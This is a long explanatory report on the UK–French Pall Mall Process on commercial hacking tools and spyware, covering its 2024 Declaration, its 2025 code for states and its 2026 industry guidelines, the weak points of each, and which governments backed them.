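# The Pall Mall Process: how the UK and France framed voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools

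## The Lancaster House conference and the 2024 declaration

The Pall Mall Process is a diplomatic initiative on the trade in hacking tools and services. The United Kingdom and France launched it on 6 February 2024 at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London, and named it after the street beside the house. It has since produced a voluntary code for states (April 2025) and voluntary guidelines for companies (November 2026). Both build on the Declaration that participants issued at the launch, which has twelve numbered paragraphs and an annex of working definitions. The current version of the Declaration is the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025).

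### What the market sells

The Declaration covers "commercially available cyber intrusion capabilities" (CCICs), which are tools and services that companies sell for breaking into computer systems or interfering with them. Annex A sets out the main kinds.

Spyware is the best-known category. Annex A defines it as commercial software that gives its user remote access to a device without the consent of whoever uses, administers or owns the device, letting the buyer copy, change or delete the device's data. It may also record calls and video or track the device's location. Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group, made the category famous. *Harmonizing Recent Campaigns to Tame the Hacking Marketplace* (Landi, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, quotes NSO's claim that only government intelligence and law-enforcement agencies use its products.

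Spyware gets into a device through an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix yet exists. In *Le processus de Pall Mall* (2025), Léonard Rolland, the French foreign ministry's deputy director for cybersecurity, puts the price of a single zero-day at up to several million euros, depending on its rarity. Once the software's maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes an "n-day" and can be exploited only on machines that have not been updated. According to *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*, Digital Watch's summary of a 2023 British assessment, the main customers for zero-days are states and the companies that sell them intrusion products.

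Other sellers offer a service. Access-as-a-service sellers provide the way into a system, and the customer does the rest. Hacking-as-a-service companies supply the capability and often the infrastructure, while the customer typically picks the targets and receives the stolen information. Hackers-for-hire use their own tools, know whom they are attacking and sometimes choose the target themselves. Rolland's example is I-SOON, a Chinese company whose offensive work came to light in 2024. Britain imposed sanctions on it in December 2025. The UK government said in *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025) that the firm had targeted more than 80 government and industry systems around the world.

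I-SOON also shows how loose the categories are. Annex A describes hackers-for-hire as "unaffiliated" individuals or groups, yet it lists them under cyber intrusion companies, a category that also includes firms offering hacker-for-hire services. The annex also covers destructive tools such as ransomware and wipers, which erase data. It excludes security testing authorized by the system's owner and bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws so they can be fixed.

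According to the British trade association techUK (2025), some of these products go straight to the end user, typically a police force or an intelligence agency. Others pass through a long chain of firms. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, traced connections among 435 entities in 42 countries in the spyware market alone. A follow-up on middlemen, the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), describes brokers and resellers as essential connectors in the supply chain and their opacity as a gap in current policy. The Declaration does count brokers, resellers and investors as part of the market.

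### Why the two governments acted

By early 2024, journalists and researchers had documented years of abuse of commercial spyware. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found evidence that the Saudi government had planted NSO spyware on the devices of people close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before his murder in 2018 (Freedom House, 2026). In April 2023, it reported that new NSO tools had been used to break into the iPhones of Mexican human rights defenders (Insurance Journal, 2023).

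The United States blacklisted NSO after a press investigation, but governments turned to other suppliers, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found. In Greece, government operators used Cytrox's Predator spyware to hack the phones of the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis. In autumn 2023, Amnesty International said that Vietnamese agents might be behind a worldwide Predator campaign against officials, journalists and civil society, according to Morningstar's *France, UK seek greater regulation of commercial spyware*.

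Western governments were also targets. According to Landi, the White House announced in 2023 that commercial spyware had targeted at least fifty American officials. The trade was therefore as much a counterintelligence problem as a human rights one for the UK and France.

The British case for action rested heavily on an intelligence assessment that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published in April 2023. The NCSC found that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, some for legitimate police work and others to target journalists, activists, dissidents and foreign officials. It expected hackers-for-hire to make targeting less predictable. It also thought that any oversight of the sector would almost certainly lack international consensus and be hard to enforce, as The Record reported in *More than 80 countries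 have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. The UK and France began the Pall Mall Process ten months after the assessment.

Threat analysts normally ask what an actor intends and what it is able to do. In *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, NCSC analyst Annabel W explains that both questions are harder to answer when the developer, seller or investor is one or more steps removed from the attack and the product has both lawful and malicious uses. Her team still judged it almost certain that, without a change of course, the sector would expand and the threat would grow over five years.

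The figure of about 100 countries, now common in accounts of the process, came later. The NCSC gave it at its CYBERUK conference in Glasgow in April 2026, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). Michael Casey, then head of the main American counterintelligence body, had already cited "nearly 100" in an interview with Breaking Defense (2025). The rise from 80 to 100 is only a rough guide to growth, because the 2023 number counted buyers of spyware over a decade, while the 2026 number, as reported, covers "commercial cyber intrusion software", which may be a wider class. Neither figure measures how many buyers misused the software.

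France came to the issue through diplomacy, starting with the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Emmanuel Macron launched in 2018. The Call is a set of principles open to companies and civil society groups as well as states. Rolland describes the Pall Mall Process as an offshoot of the Call for one sector, with the same mixed membership. According to BAE Systems' *Countering Irresponsible Cyber Proliferation*, British and French leaders agreed in March 2023 to act internationally against commercial cyber proliferation. Later that month both countries joined nine others in a statement against the misuse of spyware. In November, at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on global governance, they called for tighter regulation of commercial surveillance software, which SecurityWeek's *France, UK Seek Greater Regulation of Commercial Spyware* linked to the Pegasus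 and Predator scandals. The two hosts' joint communiqué after Lancaster House, the UK government's *Cybersecurity* (2024), names the Paris Call, the leaders' summit and the Forum as the origins of the process.

### The conference of 6 and 7 February 2024

Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, opened the two-day meeting. In *Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden's speech at the UK-France Cyber Proliferation conference*, he warned of "have-a-go hackers" who could cause great disruption with little skill, and said that advances in technology, including AI, were making cyber weapons cheaper and easier to use. He accepted that commercial hacking tools often have legitimate uses in law enforcement and national security. He wanted the scope to include exploits, hackers-for-hire and destructive tools as well as spyware, and he offered the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park three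 months earlier, as a model for bringing states, companies and civil society together. He also announced an extra £1 million for Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs early-warning systems for cyber attacks.

The UK government's press release, *Deputy Prime Minister hosts first global conference targeting 'hackers for hire'*, cited the NCSC's assessment that the commercial intrusion sector doubles every ten years and its estimate that spyware is used maliciously against thousands of people a year. Some of that spyware is "zero-click", meaning it works without the victim opening a link or doing anything else.

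NCC Group (2024), a British cybersecurity company that took part, counted 34 states, 39 companies and 26 civil society representatives at the conference. Its head of government affairs, Kat Sommer, spoke there and welcomed what she saw as consensus that legitimate use of intrusion tools makes the digital world more secure. The British press release reported that "over 35 states" attended, while Business Recorder's *Britain, France lead 35 nations agreement on controlling spyware, mercenary hackers* reported that 35 nations signed. The Declaration lists only 26 states, including one added a year later, and two regional organisations, so Business Recorder's figure probably reflects attendance.

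### The argument of the Declaration

The participants begin by arguing that a growing market widens the pool of state and non-state actors who can break into systems, which creates more opportunities for malicious use and makes defence harder. Unless governments and others act together, the participants expect more attacks on journalists, activists, human rights defenders and officials, and they see a risk that destructive tools will reach criminals. They also fear unintentional escalation between states. According to Rolland, the spread of these tools makes it harder to work out who carried out an attack, which makes such escalation a more serious concern.

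The participants agree that many commercial hacking tools can serve legitimate purposes, but they reject developing or using them in ways that threaten human rights or the stability of cyberspace, or that are inconsistent with international law. They also reject using the tools without appropriate safeguards and oversight. They praise good-faith security research, penetration testing and defensive bug bounties, all of which involve looking for ways to break in.

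The participants draw on existing international law, including human rights law and the law of armed conflict, which applies to what states do in cyberspace, and on three of the UN's norms of responsible state behaviour. These norms are voluntary. A UN Group of Governmental Experts set them out in 2015 and elaborated on them in 2021, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. Under norm 13(e), states should respect human rights online. Under norm 13(i), they should seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions in technology. Under norm 13(j), they should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, so that makers can fix them. This last norm is in tension with the market that the Declaration describes, because a government that buys a zero-day in order to use it has an interest in nobody reporting the flaw. The participants do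 not address this tension. For companies, they point to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are also non-binding.

Four "pillars" are to frame later work:

- Accountability: activity should be legal and responsible, with states answerable for conduct inconsistent with international human rights law and non-state actors answerable in domestic systems.
- Precision: those who develop and use the tools should avoid or mitigate unintended, illegal or irresponsible consequences.
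- Oversight: buyers and vendors alike should have assessment and due-diligence checks in place to keep activity lawful and responsible.
- Transparency: companies and users should understand their supply chains and have grounds to trust the vendors they deal with.

The declaration is cautiously worded. Its accountability pillar uses "as appropriate" twice and assigns nobody to hold states to account. Checks under the oversight pillar "may" incorporate necessity and proportionality, the usual tests for surveillance under human rights law. The transparency pillar covers dealings between businesses and their customers, and does not oblige a government to disclose what it has bought or to tell people that it has hacked them.

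The participants target proliferation and irresponsible use, but they do not call for an end to the trade. Annex A defines neither term, though the 2025 code for states later did. The annex defines spyware by the absence of the device owner's consent, so the definition covers both a phone tap under a judge's warrant and the hacking of a dissident. Which of these is irresponsible depends on the purpose, the law and the safeguards, and on this point the participants only "resolve to explore the parameters of both legitimate and responsible use". Critics later attacked the framing as a way of making spyware normal.

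This choice differed from American policy at the time. The United States, as Landi describes it, concentrated on spyware and used sanctions, export controls and visa restrictions against named firms and people. Britain and France addressed the whole market, avoided naming and shaming, and tried to involve governments beyond their usual allies. Landi regards an outright ban as untenable because security researchers and governments both need some access to the tools. But she warned that without concrete action, the British and French effort could remain largely symbolic.

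The scope is broad but excludes tools that governments make for themselves, as Panagiotopoulos (2026) points out in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*. This is a sizeable exclusion. Landi recalls that North Korea and Russia reused an exploit that came from the US government in the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which were among the most damaging on record, and no vendor had sold it to them.

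### The companies and civil society groups on the list

The Declaration has 14 entries under industry, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the cyber arm of the defence company BAE Systems, security firms such as ESET, NCC Group and Sekoia.io, and the bug bounty platforms HackerOne and YesWeHack. Apple is not listed, although the British government had announced it as an attendee and The Record's *Britain and France to discuss misuse of commercial cyber intrusion tools* later included it among the companies that had joined.

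Another 12 entries come from civil society and academia, including the Atlantic Council, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, a London defence think tank), the CyberPeace Institute, Shadowserver and a few individual scholars. The list does not include Citizen Lab or Amnesty International, whose researchers had exposed several of the best-known abuses.

NSO Group and Cytrox do not either. The British government had promised that vendors "involved in developing and selling cyber intrusion tools and services" would attend, but it had not publicly named them by the eve of the meeting, according to The Record's *Britain and France assemble diplomats for international agreement on spyware*. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the launch drew large technology and security firms but none of the controversial businesses whose products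 had been linked to abuses. The organisers have since chosen to exclude some of those businesses, as diplomatic sources told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies that are under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating states.

Leaving out sanctioned firms was reasonable, since taking part could help them rehabilitate themselves. But it also meant that most of the companies that attended had little to change. A year later, Sommer, whose own firm had signed, raised this problem in RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*, asking how the process would reach the people whose conduct had to change for it to make a real difference.

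## The 2025 code for states and the 2026 guidelines for companies

After Lancaster House, the UK and France set out to turn the Declaration's principles into specific policies for governments. They began with a consultation on good practice, which the UK government ran with France from August to October 2024. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, writes in *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (2025) that the organisers also asked states to complete a survey of what they already did, as a basis for the drafting. Foreign ministries had to ask other ministries and agencies for the answers, she writes. She later told Panagiotopoulos that the drafting had set off debates inside governments that had never happened before.

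The hosts published a summary of the responses about a year after the launch, with a notice that it was not British or French policy. The UK government's *Consultation on Good Practices Summary Report* found, among other things, that the market's incentives were unbalanced and that the market needed a clearer definition. According to The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand*, participants were particularly worried that the market rewards people for hoarding software flaws instead of getting them fixed.

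Participants negotiated largely by sending in tracked changes to a shared draft, then decided whether to endorse the result. Companies, academics and civil society groups also commented, and Paulus found that several of them could see their input in the final version. Because endorsement was voluntary, a government that disliked a phrase could press for softer wording or decline to endorse the text, which probably explains some of the hedging in it.

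The second conference met at the French foreign ministry in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025. The ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) reports that 45 states and international organisations attended. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, opened the conference by calling the spread of commercial hacking tools a "time bomb", as Rolland recalls. Twenty-one governments had backed the Code by the end of the second day, and others joined later.

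### Two definitions

The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) opens with a preface on the threat and the relevant international law. In the preface, the supporting states define the two terms that the Declaration left open.

"Irresponsible use" has three elements: use that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace; use without appropriate safeguards and oversight; and use inconsistent with international law or the UN's framework for state behaviour online. It is unclear whether any one of these is enough. The Declaration suggests it is, but a government could read the last two as conditions on the first. Hacking that threatens human rights would then be irresponsible only if it also lacked safeguards or broke the law.

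The definition ends "with due regard to domestic law where relevant". Paulus asks what happens when a practice is legal under domestic law but violates internationally recognised human rights, and finds no answer in the text. She also notes that governments have no agreed way to tell when someone has breached the UN framework or threatened "the stability of cyberspace".

She mentions an alternative from the researcher James Shires, who would distinguish "permissioned" from "unpermissioned" intrusion. This distinction is easier to apply and would keep routine security testing free of export controls. But like the Declaration's definition of spyware, it would not separate lawful surveillance from abuse.

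"Proliferation" means the uncontrolled spread of these tools in a way that significantly widens access and the potential for irresponsible use. Because the spread must be uncontrolled, a sale under a proper export licence does not count, even if it lets one more government break into phones. Paulus contrasts this with the classical view of proliferation, in which every additional holder of a tool raises the odds that somebody will abuse it.

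### The four pillars

The rest of the Code consists of 13 commitments under the Declaration's four pillars, followed by 47 practices for carrying them out.

Accountability is the longest pillar and deals mostly with the market. Governments should limit each export licence to a specific end-user and a defined lawful purpose, and grant it only if these raise no concern about responsible use or diversion to someone else (practice 8.b.ii). They should explore ways to bar irresponsible vendors from government contracts (8.c.iii). They should also identify ways to penalise people and companies that carry out, facilitate or benefit from irresponsible use, such as prosecution, financial restrictions or travel bans (8.d.i). Victims should have procedures for claiming redress, with access to effective remedies in court or elsewhere (8.e.i).

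Precision mainly concerns how governments use the tools. Governments should use them only where necessary for lawful purposes, such as national security, defence, the investigation of serious crime or cybersecurity (9.a.iii). Each government chooses its own principles for judging individual operations, and the suggested examples include proportionality and time limits. Under this pillar, states should also look for ways to compare their domestic rules, so that irresponsible firms have less reason to move to wherever the rules are loosest.

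Under the oversight pillar, a government should follow and record a clear process for approving each use. A court, an independent authority or a legislature should be able to review that use, with guarantees of independence and impartiality (10.a.ii). The reviewers should have the means to understand the technology. The pillar also covers people who learn to hack in government service and then sell those skills on the market. Its suggestions include controls on researchers who contract with governments. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins on governance of hacking tools* suggests that these controls could lead to restrictive licensing of legitimate security research.

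The Code addresses hoarded zero-days mainly in its transparency pillar. Governments should define an evaluation process for decisions about vulnerabilities that have come to light (11.b.i), which in practice means deciding whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for use. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, a government that buys or exploits a zero-day has no duty under the Code to notify the vendor. The Code also does not prohibit governments from buying high-risk spyware.

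### How firm the wording is

Each group of practices appears under the words "we will commit to", which sound firm for a voluntary document, but the commitments are broad. One is to incentivise responsible activity across the market. The description accompanying the UK government's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025) presents the practices as a range of policy options for meeting the commitments. A state can therefore meet the commitment on incentives without barring any vendor.

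The code's 47 practices vary greatly in how strongly they are worded. Seven begin with "ensuring" and mostly concern export licences and the government's own use of the tools. Seventeen begin with "exploring" opportunities, and a government could satisfy these just by discussing them. The three practices that would most help outsiders check on a government are all in this weaker group: channels for reporting abuse (8.e.iv), reporting on oversight (10.a.v), and transparency about exports, procurement and use (11.b.iv).

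Qualifiers loosen the text further. The whole list is "subject to national legal frameworks" and to the limits of national jurisdiction. Export controls apply "where applicable and as appropriate", and states are to have national rules on the trade in place "to the extent possible". Some of this is unavoidable, because legal systems differ and no government can regulate a company outside its jurisdiction. But the qualifiers still let a government back the Code while changing very little.

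Paulus divides the Code's market rules into two groups, with punitive measures and regulations in one and aspirational proposals in the other. She puts limits on buying from irresponsible suppliers in the first group, which seems generous because the practice on barring vendors only has governments "exploring opportunities" to do so. Her decision to count human rights checks by vendors as aspirational is better supported, since governments are only meant to explore opportunities to encourage companies to carry them out.

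The supporting states say they "intend to regularly review progress" and will keep the Code up to date with the threat. They set no date for a review, no duty to report and no penalty for a state that does nothing.

### A hypothetical sale

Suppose a firm in a supporting state sells phone spyware to a foreign police force, which uses it on a journalist investigating corruption.

If the firm's product is not on the state's control list, the government need only explore opportunities to update the list. If it is, the firm first needs an export licence. Licensing officials should consider the risk of internal repression or serious human rights violations (8.b.i). They should also name the police force as the end-user and define the purpose, such as investigating organised crime. On a literal reading of 8.b.ii, any concern about lawful and responsible use should stop the sale. But the same sentence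 warns against "undue market restrictions", and officials decide for themselves what evidence amounts to a concern. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has since tried to narrow this discretion with its *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026), which clarifies for the Code's supporters how such controls can apply to these tools.

If the police who have the spyware work for a government that supports the Code, that government should make sure that the operation has a lawful purpose, that somebody has approved it and recorded the decision, and that an independent body can review it. Hacking a journalist to find a source would almost certainly fail these tests. However, the police may describe the journalist as a suspect in a national security case, and the Code leaves it to national law to define such cases. If their government does not support the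 Code, none of these practices applies to it. No practice specifically covers checks by the exporting state on how a customer uses the product after delivery. The licence may also outlast the conditions that justified it because, as Paulus observes, governments change and new leaders may be less restrained than their predecessors.

Neither government has to tell the journalist about the hack, even after an investigation has confirmed it, so the journalist has to find out some other way. Governments should offer cybersecurity advice to people at high risk, including journalists (8.e.ii). They should also identify opportunities to protect independent researchers, who have uncovered many of the known cases, from lawsuits meant to intimidate them (11.a.ii).

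With proof, the journalist can seek redress. If both governments support the Code, each should provide a procedure for this "where necessary". A claim against the police in the journalist's own country depends on the courts there. In the exporting country, the journalist could try to sue the firm, but police from the journalist's country would probably claim the immunity that states usually have in each other's courts. The Code's supporters encourage cross-border cooperation on investigations "where relevant and appropriate", but do not address immunity.

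The firm's home government can also prosecute the firm, restrict its finances, or stop buying from it. The Code lists these options, and officials who want to act can cite it to reluctant colleagues. But under the relevant practices, governments agree only to identify such measures and explore their use, so they can decline to act without breaking a promise. A government that relies on the same spyware for its own investigations has an obvious reason to hold back.

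### The guidelines for companies

The Code affects companies only through governments, and participants in Paris had not agreed on how it would change companies' behaviour. Paulus told The Record at the time that "you can't slap the same rules on spyware vendors as on exploit brokers". She hoped for a document that could guide procurement, export controls and companies' compliance offices, but did not expect one within a year.

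The hosts opened a second consultation on 20 November 2025, this time on good practice for organisations in and around the trade, and gave respondents until 22 December. The UK government's notice, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025), said that answering the questionnaire did not commit respondents to the process or make them members of it. Companies could therefore contribute without being publicly associated with the initiative and without the hosts vouching for them. The organisers wanted to hear from vulnerability researchers and exploit developers, among others, according to techUK's *Offensive cyber industry invited to share views* (2025).

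Panagiotopoulos reports 68 responses, 27 of them from private industry, including firms in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Respondents stressed vetting customers, checking supply chains, and being open about who ultimately owns a company. The summary he saw also described uneven practice among firms that differed in size, maturity and commitment. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told him that drafting was moving very quickly and without substantive engagement from human rights experts. Diplomats answered that the pace reflected international demand for swift action.

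Governments endorsed the Industry Guidelines on 11 November 2026 at the third conference, which very probably met in Paris. Panagiotopoulos had reported in July that the organisers expected to finish the text at the Paris Peace Forum, and *2026 Forum* (Paris Peace Forum, 2026) lists sessions in the city on 10 and 11 November.

The guidelines have four pillars, which differ from those of the Code: compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance. According to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, the recommendations for companies include obeying export controls, setting up a process for assessing risks, protecting access to their tools with technical controls such as encryption, and continuously monitoring who can use them. Martin says the advice also applies to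 businesses that finance the trade, not only those that develop or sell the tools.

The most important advice is that a company should halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Without new exploits from the vendor, a customer's product may soon stop working on updated phones. In the hypothetical sale, this advice partly fills the gap that the Code leaves after delivery. The firm should monitor its police customer and cut it off once a credible risk of serious misuse appears. But the firm is judging its own client, and it loses revenue if it cuts that client off. Companies need only "consider" remedies for victims of human rights abuses.

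Civil society groups had wanted more. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Starks that they had pressed for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable its product remotely, and for more transparency and stronger due diligence. At the 2025 conference, JD Work of the US National Security Council had already told a workshop that building protections against abuse into the tools was impossible. He added that the best deterrent was for bad actors to know that "we'll kill them", which startled delegates and which The Record took to be metaphorical. The negotiators did move towards the human rights groups in other respects. Allison Pytlak, who directs the cyber programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that earlier drafts had focused more on national security and proliferation and that the final version was better balanced.

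Governments, but not industry organisations, endorsed the guidelines. There are no penalties for ignoring them, and Martin reports that the pressure to comply should come from governments as buyers of the tools and licensers of their export. The guidelines therefore depend on the Code. A ministry could write them into its contracts, or a licensing office could refuse exporters that disregard them, and either would give companies a commercial reason to comply. In the hypothetical sale, the home government can put pressure on the firm only through the licence, unless it is also a customer. A vendor based in a country outside the process, with no customers in participating countries, would face neither kind of pressure.

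### Artificial intelligence

In paragraph 2.b of the Code, the supporting states accept that AI can help defenders detect and respond to attacks. They also expect new technologies such as AI to make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor and regulate, and to increase the threat from irresponsible use. None of the 47 practices mentions AI, so the only policy that addresses this forecast is the general promise to keep the Code up to date.

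By November 2026, AI had moved up the agenda. Starks reports that its possible effect on the process was a key topic at the third conference. According to Martin, the French foreign ministry said participants would keep working as AI, "the growing automation of certain functions" and new business models raised fresh questions for governments and companies.

Most of the process's instruments depend on a transaction, such as an export that a government can license or a purchase from a vendor that it can ban. If a police force or a criminal group could produce its own exploits with a general-purpose AI model, there might be no sale of an intrusion tool to license or ban.

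### Following up

Rolland wrote in July 2025 that implementation was the most crucial phase. France and the UK had already promised to track progress in the French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025). They have since supported quarterly workshops where governments that back the Code share good practice. Panagiotopoulos reports that the two countries also intend to measure the effect of the Code's recommendations.

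Paulus proposed a more formal system in 2025. A group of academics and civil society organisations, funded by governments and industry, would record violations of the Code and efforts to implement it. States would write national reports and complete a common survey so their answers could be compared, and a small secretariat might eventually coordinate the work. She thought it extremely unlikely that like-minded governments would publicly accuse one another of falling short, and expected civil society groups to do much of the naming and shaming.

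Nineteen months after the Paris conference, the process still had no such system. Pytlak told Starks that countries were taking steps at home, but there was no coherent way to track them and not really any "feedback or reporting mechanism". In November 2026, delegates spent much of their time on how to make follow-up to both the Code and the new guidelines more concrete.

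## Which governments signed and which stayed out

Fourteen governments endorsed the Industry Guidelines in November 2026, compared with the 27 that back the Code. Eight states that signed the Declaration have never backed the Code, and nine of the Code's supporters have not signed the Declaration.

### The three lists

The table combines the UK government's lists for the Declaration and the Code with the report by Martin, who names six of the 14 governments that endorsed the Industry Guidelines. A dash in the last column means only that he does not name the country.

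| Governments | Declaration (2024) | Code (2025) | Industry Guidelines (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom | Yes | At launch | Yes |
| United States | Yes | By 25 April 2025 | Yes |
| Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland | Yes | At launch | – |
| Finland, Romania, South Korea | Yes | By 25 April 2025 | – |
| Belgium | Yes | 23 October 2025 | – |
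| Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Czechia, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore | Yes | No | – |
| Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Kosovo, Luxembourg, Moldova, Netherlands, Slovakia | No | At launch | – |
| Latvia | No | Between April and October 2025 | – |
| African Union, Gulf Cooperation Council | Yes | No | – |
| **Total** | 26 states, 2 organisations | 27 states | 14 states |

A "yes" means something different in each column. The Declaration lists states and organisations as "represented", which is weaker than signing. Being listed probably still required consent, because more states attended the conference than appear on the list, and the UK government added Slovenia only a year later. Governments "support" the Code and "endorse" the Industry Guidelines. The UK government has not used these terms consistently. Its page for the Code says that participants "signed" the Declaration, and it announced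 Finland and Latvia as "supporters" of the Code but Belgium as a "signatory". None of the three texts is binding, so the wording has no legal effect.

The number of governments supporting the Code grew from 21 to 27. The French Foreign Ministry counted 21 on 4 April 2025, the last day of the Paris conference. Romania joined the following Monday, and the United States, Finland and South Korea were on the list by 25 April, which explains why the ministry elsewhere gives the Code's "initial backing" as 25 states. Latvia and then Belgium brought the total to 27. In November 2025 the UK government wrote of "over 27 countries", but the list contains exactly 27 names, and Martin also gave the total as 27 a year later.

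European states make up a larger share of the Code's supporters than of the states on the Declaration. Only four of the Code's 27 supporters are outside Europe (Ghana, Japan, South Korea and the United States), compared with eight of the 26 states on the Declaration. The Code has no supporter in Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia. The African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council are on the Declaration, but their presence did not commit their members. Ghana is the only African Union member that backs the Code. None of the Gulf Cooperation Council's six members backs it, including Saudi Arabia, the government in the Khashoggi case.

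### Fewer backers for the Industry Guidelines

About a third of the 43 countries represented at the November 2026 conference endorsed the guidelines. The fairest comparison is with the Code on its first day, when it had 21 backers from a similar number of participants. By that measure, the guidelines had a third less support at launch.

The drop is surprising, because the guidelines are addressed to companies and require less of governments than the Code does. Martin writes that it is unclear why so many of the Code's supporters did not back the guidelines. One possible reason is that the hosts drafted them quickly, and governments that need several ministries to clear a text had not finished by the day of the conference. The Code gained six supporters in its first seven months, so the guidelines may gain some too.

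The guidelines had 14 endorsers at the conference, so at least 13 of the Code's 27 supporters did not endorse them there. Martin gives the number as 15, which would be right if two of the 14 endorsers had never backed the Code. The six endorsers he names all back it, so his report doesn't confirm this, and a subtraction error would explain the figure equally well.

### The United States

The United States joined the Declaration and sent a delegation to the Paris conference, but did not back the Code there. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief Asia saw this as a possible sign that Washington was withdrawing from multilateral initiatives. The Trump administration had taken office less than three months earlier, and its foreign policy was hard to predict.

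The US administration joined within three weeks. The UK government announced American and Romanian support in the same update, and later added Finland and South Korea. The delay may therefore have been procedural. Martin had already suggested in The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand*, published days after the conference, that more countries might join in the coming days and weeks.

The United States endorsed the Industry Guidelines in November 2026. The Biden administration was in office when the Declaration came out, so American support for the process has survived a change of president. That support matters because the United States has more influence over the market than most participants, as a customer and through its sanctions and export controls.

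The UK government's update gives no American reason for joining the Code, and the State Department did not respond when Starks asked for comment on the guidelines. An anonymous participant in the Paris conference told The Record they thought the United States in particular would welcome a clear division between compliant and noncompliant companies, because it would make it easier to decide where to apply countermeasures. That possible motive would fit the American habit of penalising named firms, but it is only one participant's reading.

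In March 2023, the United States led a separate joint statement against the misuse of spyware, which Britain and France signed. By early 2025 the statement had 23 signatories, according to CyberScoop's *Voluntary ‘Pall Mall Process’ seeks to curb spyware abuses*, and many of them also backed the Code.

### Britain's other close allies

Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership and, as The Record notes, usually support one another's diplomacy on cyber security. All five signed the Declaration, but Britain was the only one of them to back the Code at its launch. The United States backed it later, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand still have not.

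The Record attributed the Canadian and Australian absences to elections, though it quoted neither government in support. The guess was reasonable in April 2025, because governments usually avoid new international commitments during a campaign. But both countries had voted by early May, and neither had joined by the time the UK government added Belgium in October, so the elections cannot explain why they stayed out after the launch. They also cannot explain the absence of New Zealand, which had no general election that year.

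Indifference to spyware probably does not explain why Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Norway stayed out of the Code. All four had joined the American-led statement on spyware by November 2024, according to The Baltic Times' *Latvia and other countries to tackle proliferation and misuse of commercial spyware* (2024). The Code also covers exploits and hackers-for-hire, and a government whose intelligence agencies buy exploits might hesitate over that wider scope. This is speculation, though, and the same concern did not stop Britain, France or the United States from signing.

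Cyprus, Czechia, Malaysia and Singapore are the other four states listed on the Declaration that have not backed the Code. Belgium was in the same position until it backed the Code in October 2025, so a long delay does not necessarily mean refusal.

### Israel, India and Spain

Israel, where NSO Group is based, is the most important absentee. When the Code came out, CyberScoop noted that Israel is a major hub for spyware firms. It added that the Code's first supporters included some confirmed or suspected users of spyware but few of the worst alleged abusers. In July 2026, Panagiotopoulos reported that Israel was still not participating, and neither was India, which also has commercial providers of intrusion tools.

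Panagiotopoulos gives no official reason for either absence and calls both unsurprising to some extent. A government with a domestic industry has exports to protect, and it may see no advantage in accepting standards that other governments wrote without it. These explanations are guesses, because neither government makes these arguments in the sources that discuss its absence.

Sales from Israel and India fall outside the Code's practices on export licences. Supporting states can still put pressure on an Israeli or Indian vendor if they are its customers, or if it has a subsidiary or holding company on their territory. Otherwise they have to rely on measures such as sanctions.

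A company can also approach the process when its government does not. According to The Record's sources, NSO Group was in the early stages of engaging with the process by April 2025. Diplomats later said the process would not consult sanctioned companies.

Spain is a different case because it is an EU member and a close partner of both hosts. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that its absence was "striking". Nineteen of the EU's 27 members back the Code, and Spain is by far the largest of the eight that do not. The others are Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Lithuania, Malta and Portugal. Paulus did not suggest a reason for Spain's absence, and Panagiotopoulos reports no explanation from the Spanish government.

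### Supporters with vendors or scandals of their own

The number of supporters is a poor measure of how much of the market they can influence. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, but Panagiotopoulos lists it with Italy and Ireland among the countries that host spyware vendors or parts of their corporate structures. A vendor may have its developers in one country, its holding company in a second and its sales office in a third. The country with the holding company may never receive an export licence application, but it can still use company law to find out who owns the business or restrict what it does. In the Code, governments agree to explore defining which entities under their jurisdiction may hold, sell or rent intrusion tools (8.c.ii), and Luxembourg could apply such a rule to a holding company whose products never enter the country.

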